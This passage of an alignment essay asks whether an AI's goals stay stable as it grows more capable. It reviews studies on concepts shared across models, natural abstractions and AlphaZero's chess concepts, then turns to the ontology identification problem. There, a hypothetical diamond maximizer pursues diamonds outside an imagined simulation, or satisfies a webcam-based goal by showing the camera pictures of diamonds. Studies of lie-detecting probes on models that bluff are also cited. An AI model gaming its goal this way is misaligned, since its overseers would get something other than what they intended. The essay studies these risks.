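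Chen and colleagues sorted the features in GPT-2 small into structural and semantic ones by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They classed a feature as structural if it fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it fired only on the fruit. Structural features mostly carried over to GPT-2 medium, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for additional, more specific semantic directions.

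This result is awkward for anyone who expects convergence to keep goals stable, because concepts such as truth and harm are semantic. But it doesn't show which group they fall into, and the sorting was noisy. A feature can also change its role when transferred to another model. One feature switched off part of the attention mechanism in GPT-2 small. It did the same in GPT-2 medium but also switched on another part, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why.

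### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single dictionary of 32,768 features for four models from different developers, with one to two billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into scores for the features, and its own decoder, which turns the scores back into activations.

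The sharing of features between models is partly a result of how the method is trained. For each piece of text, the method rescales the four models' scores so that no model dominates, adds them up, and keeps the 128 highest-scoring features for all four. Half the time, it instead selects the features for all four using the scores of one model picked at random. The training objective also requires each model's scores to reconstruct the other models' activations.

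Ognev and colleagues then let each model select its features independently, and counted a feature as used by a model if that model selected it on at least 0.1% of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

| Used by | Features |
|---|---|
| All four models | 10,776 |
| Two or three models | 1,650 |
| One model | 1,144 |
| No model, at this threshold | 19,190 |

All four models used about 79% of the features that at least one of them used. Even the count of 1,144 seems to overstate the differences, because when Ognev and colleagues enlarged the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the features that had looked specific to one model still did. A closer check of the most suspicious cases left 24 features that responded in only one model.

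The measured sharing depends partly on the training pressure. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations lowered the typical correlation between models' scores on a feature from 0.87 to 0.70. A harsher test is to train a separate dictionary for each model and pair up the most similar features afterwards. The typical correlation is then 0.45, against 0.79 for the shared dictionary with each model choosing alone. But even two dictionaries for the same model, trained separately from different random starting points, reach only 0.77. So pairing up features afterwards understates what models share, while training together probably overstates it.

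Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only an encoder and decoder for each. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, lost no reconstruction quality compared with a dictionary of its own, and Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, lost about 3%. This is good evidence that the features also work for models other than the four used to learn them.

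It is harder to establish whether a shared feature means the same thing in every model. In one test, researchers labelled each of 90 features separately for four models, using each model's strongest examples, before comparing the labels. For 88 of the 90, all four labels named the same concept. However, the researchers had chosen most of the 90 partly because the models' scores on them correlated, and only 15 concerned abstract topics or patterns of discourse. In a separate sample of 100 features, stratified only by how often they fired, an automatic procedure produced a clear label for about 11% of them. Dictionaries made for single models did no better, so the problem lies with labelling such features in general.

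They also searched directly for high-level concepts, starting from 13 families of concept reported in earlier interpretability work. For each family, they wrote eight matched pairs of texts and looked for a feature that responded to them in the right direction in all four models. The feature's strongest examples also had to confirm the concept. Six features passed, but most candidates failed, usually because the feature tracked a related topic. The texts for "moral wrongdoing" and the texts for "distress" led to the same feature, which represents general negative feeling. Its strongest examples include the terrible cost of a military campaign and the terrible afflictions of cancer. Cancer is not a moral wrong, so a goal that used this feature to avoid wrongdoing would already have the wrong target in all four models, however closely the feature matched across them.

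### Why the best detector is not the best push

Suppose a model represents texts in two dimensions. Its activations average (1, 1) for true statements and (0, 0) for false ones, so the mean difference is (1, 1). Within each class, the activations have a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 4 along the second, perhaps because the second also reflects how formal the text is.

A probe should rely less on the second dimension, where the difference between true and false is the same size but the noise is larger. The best linear weights divide each part of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25). The angle θ between this probe and the mean difference follows from

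cos θ = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (√2 × √1.0625) ≈ 0.857

so θ is about 31 degrees. If both classes follow bell curves, this probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one 79% of the time. A probe along the mean difference would manage 74%.

To steer the model's state toward its state on true statements, a push has to move it by equal amounts in both dimensions, because that is where the true statements lie. Noise makes the second dimension less reliable as evidence, but steering still has to move the state along it. If the behaviour depends only on how far the state moves along the mean difference, a push along the best probe is 86% as effective as a push of the same length along the mean difference.

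In real models the gap is wider. Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all in versions with further training after the initial text prediction. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with answers labelled true or false. For sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They then built a range of directions between the two extremes,

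w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the table of variances and covariances within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes full account of the noise, and a very large λ gives back the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, w(λ) is proportional to (1/(1 + λ), 1/(4 + λ)). Setting λ to the average variance, 2.5, brings the direction to about 17 degrees from the mean difference.

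A harder push has larger effects of every kind, so the steering directions were compared at strengths that had the same small side effect on next-word predictions for neutral sentences. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did. The best probes had λ near the average variance and lay roughly 63 to 76 degrees from the mean difference. For truthfulness, pushing along a direction near the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as far as the mean difference did. The best probe did better for sentiment, where it steered about as well as the mean difference, but much of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

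In Gemma, the mean-difference direction for truthfulness ranked true answers above false ones only 60% of the time, yet steering the model along it still changed its answers. So a direction that barely detects a concept can still be effective for producing it.

### What carried over between three models

Sadeghi and Becker moved both kinds of direction between their three models, using a different rule for each kind. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so they subtracted that from each AUROC before comparing probes. If the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.89, the carried probe keeps 0.39/0.46, or 85%, of the above-chance performance. For steering, they divided the effect of the carried mean difference by the effect of the target model's own. The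 table gives the share each carried direction kept.

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

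Carried probes kept 81 to 91%. Steering kept 44 to 93%, and it kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call 80% or more strong sharing and anything below 50% weak sharing. By those rules, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering result fell between the two thresholds. One case counts as shared for probes only, and two count as shared for both uses. Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency, which seems right.

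There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. First, AUROC can stay near 1 even when the two classes' scores move closer together. When measured by the distance between those scores, which has no such ceiling, carried probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. Second, the maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral sentences but only 13 to 26% on the truthfulness texts, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps and not from any difference between the models. Third, the 12 cases are not independent, because they come from only three models, and Gemma's odd mean difference alone affects eight of them.

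Results for a third concept are similar. Sadeghi and Becker found directions for "unknown", which separate questions that a model never answers correctly in six attempts from those it gets right at least once. Probes carried from one model to another kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance performance. The carried steering direction, which should make a model say that it doesn't know, produced 30 to 79% of the gain from the target model's own direction on questions where the model was wrong and unsure.

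Ognev and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method. They strengthened 12 labelled features in each of their four models and had language models judge the resulting text without knowing which feature had been strengthened. At a moderate strength, the labelled concept appeared in an extra 16 to 22% of texts, while random features of equal strength made almost no difference. Features for topics such as rock strata worked in all four models. Features that detected particular words, such as the names of months, never made any model produce those words at any strength, although all four models shared the features. They concluded that the models are more alike in what the features mean than in what each model does with them.

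### Which of the two a goal needs

The goal in the earlier truthfulness example depends on reading, because the system ranks possible answers by their score along v. That ranking has to survive in a more capable model, and the evidence on probes is fairly encouraging that it will.

But a language model usually writes its answer word by word, with no visible stage where it lists candidates and scores them. Its honesty, if it has any, may consist of certain internal states making true continuations more likely. That is closer to steering, where the evidence is weaker. Even in a system that does rank its options, a later step in the computation has to use the score. A probe that researchers add from outside may pick up information that the model never uses to produce its answer.

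So a goal needs a concept that the system can detect and that also affects its choices, and how much each matters depends on how the system makes those choices. A successful probe transfer supports only part of premise 2. The steering results don't refute the rest, since a transferred direction that keeps half its effect still works far better than a random one, and better maps between models might recover some of the lost effect. But for now, inferring "both models can have honesty as a goal" from "both models can detect honesty" relies on the less well-supported part of the premise.

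Sadeghi and Becker also found that a direction carried over from another model can work without matching the target model's own. When they carried the sentiment direction from LLaMA or Qwen into Gemma, it pointed slightly away from Gemma's own mean difference, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, yet it had about 70% of the effect. A successful transfer therefore shows that the two directions have similar effects on the tested texts, but not that the models store the concept in the same way.

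### Bigger gaps and more important concepts

The argument about stable goals concerns a system that becomes much more capable. LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B differ in developer and training data but not much in size, and the four models in SharedSAE are also close in size to one another. Transfer between such models is weak evidence about whether concepts carry over across a large gap in capability.

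Some studies have transferred concepts between models of different sizes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the activation spaces of different models are parts of one universal space. It reports transferring a steering direction for dogs from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B. The larger model, which had been continuing a passage about religion and fear of change, began to write about a dog-catcher with fleas. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports transferring steering directions between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. In most cases, the transferred directions had effects similar to those of the originals.

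These results favour the optimist, and it is reassuring that directions from weaker models work in stronger ones at all. But an eightfold step within one family of small models is modest, and the models share much of their design, which makes agreement easier. A goal is harder to carry over when the larger model has split the concept into several, and steering a model towards dogs does not test that.

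*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) used a linear map to carry steering directions for eleven concepts, including honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, from one model to another. It reports that directions from smaller models could steer larger ones. Other AI models did some of the judging, so success on honesty partly means that the output looked honest to another model.

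In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies in one family of models also detected lies in other families. It still worked when the researchers changed how they prompted the lies, from role-play to a bluffing game in which the model tries to make the user believe something false. It also worked across languages. Controlling for answer length gave mixed results across families, so part of the shared signal may be a difference in length between lies and honest answers. *Rift* treats the transfer between languages as the strongest and best-controlled part of the evidence.

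Both studies look at concepts that a goal might use, so they are more relevant here than results about concepts like "dog". What a transferred direction tracks still depends on the examples used to define it. TruthfulQA separates true answers from popular misconceptions, so a truthfulness direction that works on it probably tracks more than popular belief. But its labels come from people, so a direction for "what a careful grader accepts" would score just as well, before and after the transfer.

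## Does convergence come from the world or from shared human data?

Premise 3 is that the similarity between models continues beyond the capability levels researchers have tested. Nobody can check this directly yet, so the case for it depends on why models converge. If the structure of the world leads every capable system towards the same concepts, it should keep doing so in systems that know more than any person. If models converge because they share training data, architectures and training methods, the similarity may end when they no longer share them.

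Models may converge because each separately learned the same things about the world, or because they learned from the same human data. If shared data is the cause, we should expect them to converge only on what that data covers. Most of the models that researchers have compared learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so shared human data could explain their convergence.

### Natural abstractions and convergent ones

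Wentworth is the main advocate of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the view that convergence comes from the world. On this view, the physical world is full of natural abstractions, the compact summaries described earlier, and a wide range of systems will converge on them. The usual example is a gas, where nobody could track 10²³ molecules, but a few quantities, such as energy, volume and the number of particles, are enough to predict how the gas will affect things around it. Wentworth thinks these quantities are properties of the gas, not the observer, so an alien physicist or an AI would find them too. He also has theorems about when such summaries carry over between ontologies, but they don't establish whether real systems converge on them.

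*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a less ambitious explanation based on convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors, but they evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Learning systems may likewise arrive at the same concepts when they face similar environments and pressures and there are few good solutions. But convergence in biology also depends on other features being in place. The shark's shape needs a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same seas but look nothing like sharks.

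The most general reason for different systems to form the same concepts is the need to save computation. Describing an apple's atoms exactly takes about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few numbers, such as the apple's position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. Treating the apple as one object saves so much computation that nearly every system with limited computing power should have the concept of an object. Systems need to have more in common to share other concepts. The table sorts the essay's predictions about alien minds by what those minds would share with us, and the last column is inferred from those predictions.

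| What two systems share | Concepts that should match | When the match might end |
|---|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes | Probably never |
| A similar scale and environment | Solid objects, liquids, containers, tools, agents, markets | When one system mostly acts at a very different scale |
| Life on Earth, or human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises | When one system stops learning from human life |

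A system's design, as well as its training data, affects how closely its concepts match human ones. Image classifiers usually label ordinary photographs as people do, but they can change their answer after alterations that people barely notice. In work the essay discusses, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture, and the classifiers' concepts became much more like human ones. To make such a classifier label a cloud as a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, which makes the picture look more like a mountain to people too.

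Two similarly trained models may agree about apples because apples are a natural unit of the world, or because the models are similar. Most evidence for natural abstractions fits both explanations equally well. Only agreement between very different systems could favour the first.

One commenter on the essay doubted that the two hypotheses differ much. The commenter thought the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are almost universal. That seems right for objects and arithmetic, where both hypotheses predict much the same thing. They differ more about concepts such as money and promises. The commenter conceded that if agents had to share further pressures to converge, the natural abstraction hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be interesting.

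Another exchange was about whether things belong together objectively. Colours that are close together when coded by red, green and blue may be further apart when coded by hue, saturation and lightness. Two systems might therefore group things alike only because they happen to measure similarity the same way. A defender of natural abstractions answered with an example in which points are drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped groups, and the picture is then warped smoothly and reversibly until no clusters are visible. A learner can still work out fairly well which group each point came from, because a reversible change of coordinates preserves all the information.

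This deals with the objection about colour codes, but not with changes that discard information. Any summary of 10²³ molecules in a few numbers discards almost all the information about them.

### Does physics single out the right summaries?

Entropy, a central quantity in the theory of gases, measures how many molecular arrangements fit a given large-scale description. It therefore depends on which description an observer uses. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with N/2 molecules on each side at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes it. If all the molecules are alike, the entropy stays the same. If the two sides contain different isotopes, the entropy rises by

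ΔS = N k ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The ln 2 appears because each molecule used to have half the box available and now has all of it. An observer whose instruments cannot distinguish the isotopes can use the first description and be right about everything those instruments measure. One who can separate the isotopes needs the second. Nothing in the molecules' motion settles which description is the natural one.

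This is a limited problem for the claim that every observer would find the same summaries. Both observers agree about temperature, pressure and volume, and their choice of description isn't arbitrary, since it depends on what they can detect and what they need to predict. But what a system can detect and needs to predict changes as it becomes more capable. A system with better instruments might draw distinctions that people and current models don't, and we couldn't tell in advance from agreement among current models.

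Physical theories for different scales also don't merge smoothly. Light shining into a cup of coffee forms a bright curve on the surface. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness along this curve, while wave theory predicts finite brightness with fine fringes beside it. Newton's physics has a single "now" for the whole universe, and general relativity has none. Physicists recover Newton's version by letting the speed of light go to infinity, although that speed is a constant of nature. If physics is a patchwork of theories, each with concepts suited to its own scale, then a system that learned from data at every scale might not end up with a unified ontology.

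That is a good objection to the idea of a single endpoint, but a much weaker one to the argument about goals. Lens designers still use rays, and bridge engineers still use Newton's idea of a universal "now", long after physicists found better theories, because those concepts work well for lenses and bridges. A more capable AI would have the same reason to keep concepts such as "table" and "person" for as long as it acts in the human world, even as it adds new ones.

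Another reason for doubt is that people chose the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) points out that ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths human eyes can see, about 380 to 780 nanometres, and are usually taken from human eye level. Compression then discards details that people tend not to notice. Models might develop similar representations because their training data cover the same human-centred part of the world.

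A defender of convergence can answer that broader data should bring broader convergence. If developers add satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, models that learn from all of it should come to agree across those fields. People designed the instruments that collect such data and decided where to point them, but instruments often produce results that their designers didn't expect, so human choices can't account for everything in the data. The defender therefore seems right about whatever the data cover. The argument is less reassuring about a system that goes on to collect its own data, with instruments and questions that no person chose.

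### Accepting the measurements without Plato

Several philosophers accept that representations share a structure but deny that this shows models recovering reality itself. Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that are easy to run together:

1. Representations from different languages and modalities have a common structure.
2. The amount of common structure is growing.
3. The common structure represents the world accurately.
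4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first claim, reject the fifth and take no position on the rest, although they think there is considerable evidence for the second. The argument about stable goals doesn't need the fifth claim, but if all models approached a fundamental reality, that would be a reason to expect them to keep growing more similar.

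One of their counterexamples is the word "dragon". In a model of English, "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and in a model of Portuguese its translation lies near "serpente" and "monstro". Nobody has observed a dragon, so the models agree because English and Portuguese speakers have told similar stories. Shared culture can therefore be enough to produce agreement, though this example doesn't show that it produces most of it.

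In Ramidi and Scharp's explanation, the world contributes to convergence indirectly. Things that occur together in people's experience also tend to occur together in what people write, photograph and record, and models learn those patterns. On this account, all evidence about the world reaches models through human experience. The structure that models share might be universal on Earth and still mean little to a mind that developed elsewhere.

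*Reality and Practice* reaches a similar position through Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which explains meaning by how people use words. It treats the shared geometry as a snapshot of human practice, which keeps changing. If that is right, a model trained on the next decade's text may converge on a slightly different geometry from its predecessor's, even if both are excellent.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* highlights how a system uses its internal states. According to one family of theories, what a state represents depends on its function, including how later processes use it. Two models with matching geometry could then represent different things if they used the matching states for different purposes. This could matter when developers switch from training a model to predict text to rewarding it for completing tasks, because the new training may change a state's function while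 hardly changing the geometry.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest separating the influence of the world from that of human experience by generating pictures, sounds and text from a simulated world whose underlying factors researchers control, or by making comparisons with other species. They describe a study by Cichy and colleagues in which the pattern of similarities among people's brain responses to 92 pictures of objects correlated with the pattern in macaque monkeys. Human text cannot explain this correlation, since monkeys don't read. But people and monkeys inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so it is weak evidence that separate learners converge.

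### Chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, comes closer to a separate learner. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person. McGrath and colleagues found human-like concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) later looked for concepts that people lack, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

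They represented each concept as a vector that scores positions with the concept above positions without it. Of the vectors that meet this condition, their method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which favours vectors that use few neurons. They first tested the method on concepts people already have. In a late layer, the condition held on new positions 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles, and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along a strategic theme's vector could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use these concepts as well as contain them.

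Shared human data cannot fully explain convergence, because AlphaZero had none and its network still contained recognisable chess concepts while playing well above human level. But chess is a favourable case, because people invented it with exact rules, a small board and a single objective. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested that systems learning chess would share many representations, but that in a game such as Age of Empires, where a player can divide up the world in many ways, more would depend on the path each system took. Tests for concepts in networks like AlphaZero's also find only the human concepts that researchers look for.

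Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts by looking for vectors that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from weaker lines it had considered. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned late, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of it preferred different moves. Each candidate then had to pass two tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn the concept from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of candidates. The activations from AlphaZero's own games also had to reconstruct the vector better than the activations from human games did, which ruled out 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

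To support their claim that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, Schut and colleagues also ran 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games through AlphaZero, then counted how many independent dimensions the activations from each set spanned. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. Because both figures come from AlphaZero's network, they compare the positions that AlphaZero and people reach, not the concepts each uses to think about a position.

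Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted different puzzles on the same concepts. The share of puzzles on which they chose AlphaZero's move rose for all four players, from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42%, and 38 to 44%. Each player had only about 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle. The study also compared players only with their own earlier scores, so practice or easier puzzles may explain part of the improvement.

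Many of the new concepts combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated, a trick grandmasters know. Its purpose here seemed new, because the pawn's advance would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later, with no immediate attack to justify it. AlphaZero also gave less weight than people do to the value of the pieces on the board, and more to space and active pieces.

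Schut and colleagues suspect that these differences come partly from different objectives. AlphaZero plays as though its opponent will make no mistakes, and its training did not reward quick wins. Human players get tired, and when they are ahead they often simplify the position to avoid mistakes. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that concepts will match only where the pressures match.

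A system can change how much it values something without changing what the concept means. AlphaZero may give less weight than a grandmaster to having more pieces, but its network still represents which pieces are on the board, so a goal of keeping as many pieces as possible would still refer to the same thing. This is encouraging for premise 3. The result about teaching people is less encouraging, because Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that another network could learn, so it doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The rejected candidates aren't evidence of an alien way of thinking either, since many probably applied to only one position.

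### Do better models judge more like people?

If the world itself leads models to human concepts, models should agree with people more as they approach human ability. If agreement comes from human data, the choice of training data should matter more than ability. Earlier research mostly supports the data explanation. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes work in which neither models' scale nor their architecture significantly improved their agreement with human similarity judgements. It also describes a large study in which training on varied objects made models match human brain activity much more closely than training on only faces or places did.

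Large models' representations have a good deal in common with people's. Ramidi and Scharp cite a study by Du and colleagues in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and a Gemini model that accepts images made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out in groups drawn from 1,854 objects. Similar dimensions accounted for the models' choices and people's. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) found that most models agreed closely with people about how similar 30 categories of rock were to one another. Agreement about individual pairs of pictures was only modest, perhaps because most pairs had just one or two human ratings.

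Comparisons with the brain are harder to use as evidence. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different vision models matched recordings of the human visual cortex about equally well. On one of its two measures, the best models matched a person's recordings at least as well as other people's brains did. Scores are already so close to the maximum that the benchmark cannot show whether better models are still becoming more like the human brain.

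The most direct recent evidence about models above human accuracy comes from Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, who tested 45 models. In one task, the models sorted 80 filled silhouettes into 16 categories of object. Athreya and Malladi then measured whether each model made mistakes on the same silhouettes as ten people did, using

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong about a picture, and c_exp is how often that would happen by chance, given how accurate they are.

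Suppose everyone identifies the first three of four silhouettes correctly and gets the fourth wrong. A model that does the same has c_obs = 1 and κ = 1. A second model gets only the first silhouette wrong, so it is also 75% accurate, but it agrees with people on only half the silhouettes. The agreement expected by chance is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so its κ is (0.5 − 0.625)/0.375, or about −0.33.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Thirty of these shared fewer errors with people than people share with one another, typically reaching 78% of the human level. The other four, all closed commercial models, matched the human level. Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to make slightly more human-like errors, contrary to the paper's title.

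The formula also limits what κ can show about systems far above human level. A model that makes no mistakes always has a κ of 0, because it has no errors to share. Athreya and Malladi argue that the gap they found isn't a product of the measure, and the four models that closed it are evidence for this. But as accuracy approaches 100%, κ must fall whatever concepts a model uses.

A model's training also affected which of its judgements looked human. Among the image encoders, those trained on images alone did best at grouping colours, while those trained on images with captions did best at grouping objects by meaning. A model's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) similarly found no significant correlation between six vision models' task performance and how easily people could interpret their features. Interpretability did correlate strongly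 with a model's agreement with people's broad similarity judgements. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate link with performance. Still, neither study suggests that making a model more capable is enough to make it judge more like people.

### Physical concepts beyond human level

Premise 3 has fair support for physical concepts. Objects, quantities and causes are useful to almost any system that has to predict the world with limited resources, and the natural and convergent hypotheses both predict that such systems will find them. AlphaZero, which learned without human data, supports this, though only in a small, artificial world. Truth, meaning what is the case, probably belongs in this group too, because a system that couldn't track it would predict badly.

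The exact boundaries of these concepts are less secure. Better instruments can reveal distinctions that nobody needed before, as with the isotopes, and the vision studies suggest that a model's training affects which things it groups together. A goal about diamonds would probably still refer to diamonds in a far more capable system, but whether a synthetic stone, or one made of an unusual carbon isotope, counts as a diamond could depend on how that system learned.

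### Moral concepts beyond human level

The evidence is much weaker for moral concepts. Directions for honesty and harmlessness transfer between some current models, but those models all learned from human text, so this doesn't show whether the directions would transfer between models trained without it. Ramidi and Scharp note that many philosophers deny that words such as "good" and "ought" describe the world, and that many others think they describe nothing fundamental. If either group is right, models could agree about goodness because they learned from shared human writing, as they do about dragons.

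Even the commenter who defended natural abstractions guessed that "good", as people understand it, isn't one. Another commenter thought human cultures might converge on it, because moral instincts seem to be adaptations for cooperating in large groups of mostly unrelated people. An intelligent species that lived like ants might have no such concept. A third replied that instincts and concepts are different. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, but they understand both ideas. By the same reasoning, an AI could understand human goodness without having human instincts.

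The optimist's best argument is still the reply to Yudkowsky that a system must represent people's values to predict people well. The need to predict people doesn't depend on physics containing moral facts, and it could last as long as people remain an important part of the AI's environment. But it most directly preserves a concept of what people call good and how they act on it, which may differ from what is good, much as what a grader accepts may differ from what is true.

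*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model whose behaviour has led some people to think models can learn a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is natural, sufficiently capable systems that learn from human data should keep arriving at something close to it. If systems converge on it only under a narrow range of conditions, a model could agree with people in very many cases and still diverge under different training or strong optimisation. The essay leaves open which is true.

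At present, the main reason to expect shared moral concepts in more capable systems is that those systems will go on learning from people. Developers could change this by training a model mostly on tasks with automatic rewards, and much less on human writing and judgement. That training would encourage the model to represent objects and causes as strongly as before, but would do less to preserve a human concept of goodness.

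## What happens to a goal when its concept splits or is redefined?

A far more capable system might share most of our concepts and still lose its goal if it discovers that the goal concept referred to several different things, or to nothing. Premise 4 is that the new ontology contains an identifiable successor to the old concept. Often there are several candidates, and a system that represents all of them perfectly still has to choose which one to pursue.

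### The diamond maximizer

The ontology identification problem is how to preserve a goal's intended meaning through such discoveries. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains it with a diamond maximizer, an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example avoids the complexity of human values because the amount of diamond seems easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

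Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or protons. In the world-model they build, atoms are the basic objects. Each atom has a number for its type and a list of the atoms it bonds with, and carbon is type 6. To measure the amount of diamond, the system counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Because the programmers don't know about protons, the definition doesn't mention them.

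Then the system's experiments reveal nuclear physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would go on wanting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula.

In Arbital's version, the system can consider only universes made of basic atoms. Its simplest explanation of the new results is that an enormous computer made of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the system's webcam shows. The system would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. It isn't obvious what it would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe. It would behave exactly like a system that understood nuclear physics and cared only about universes with basic carbon.

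A better design would let the system adopt a model that includes nuclei, but that model might contain no type-6 objects for the old rule to count. The programmers could instead define the goal by the system's inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. But a system whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can achieve it by putting pictures in front of its webcam.

Even a sensible rebinding leaves a choice about what the goal covers. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A carbon-14 diamond counts if "carbon" now means a nucleus with six protons, but not if it means six protons and six neutrons. The old definition can't settle this, because the old ontology had no neutrons. Arbital compares the choice with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much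 to care about the chimpanzee. Redefining a goal concept in terms of its parts can therefore settle a question of value that nobody has considered.

### Four kinds of change

Pärnpuu argues that the ontology identification problem is several problems, some harder than others. One way to separate them is by what happens to the old concept.

| Change | What happens to the concept | Example | What the system must do |
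|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refinement | The system learns what the thing is made of, and the concept still covers the same cases | Water is a collection of H₂O molecules | Substitute the new description |
| Splitting | Two or more finer concepts replace it | Carbon-12 and carbon-14 | Decide which of them count |
| Redefinition | The name survives, but a new theory changes its content | Mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | Find the closest equivalent |
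| Elimination | Nothing in the world fits the concept | Witches who cause disease | Work out what the goal was for |

Simple refinement falls within Pärnpuu's easiest class, where a bridge law links a term in the old theory to a term in the new one. The system can then rewrite its goal by substituting the new term for the old one.

His next class, multiple realizability, is harder. In these cases, one concept corresponds to many different lower-level states. For example, two people who touch something hot both feel pain, even if their brain activity differs. A system with the goal of relieving pain would have to recognise all the brain states that count as pain and treat them alike. As with isotopes, the physical differences between two brain states don't determine whether they should count as the same for the goal.

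Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest class. He follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that the concepts of two theories can have no logical connection, even if both theories predict the same observations well. Newton's and Einstein's accounts of planetary motion are the standard example. Pärnpuu argues that neither bridge laws nor more data would be enough in such a case, so the system would need to understand the theories themselves. That may be too pessimistic about practical goals, since a system that has to keep a lorry under its weight limit would load it the same way under either theory.

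Pärnpuu treats elimination as a special case, which he calls a warrantless goal. If medieval engineers had built a machine to fight disease by killing witches, it would eventually find that killing them had no effect on disease, but no bridge law connects witches to bacteria. Someone who knew what the machine was for could redirect it towards infections. His human example is a devout Christian who loses her faith but goes on helping the poor because it still matters to her for other reasons. A machine with only the witch-killing goal would have nothing similar to rely on.

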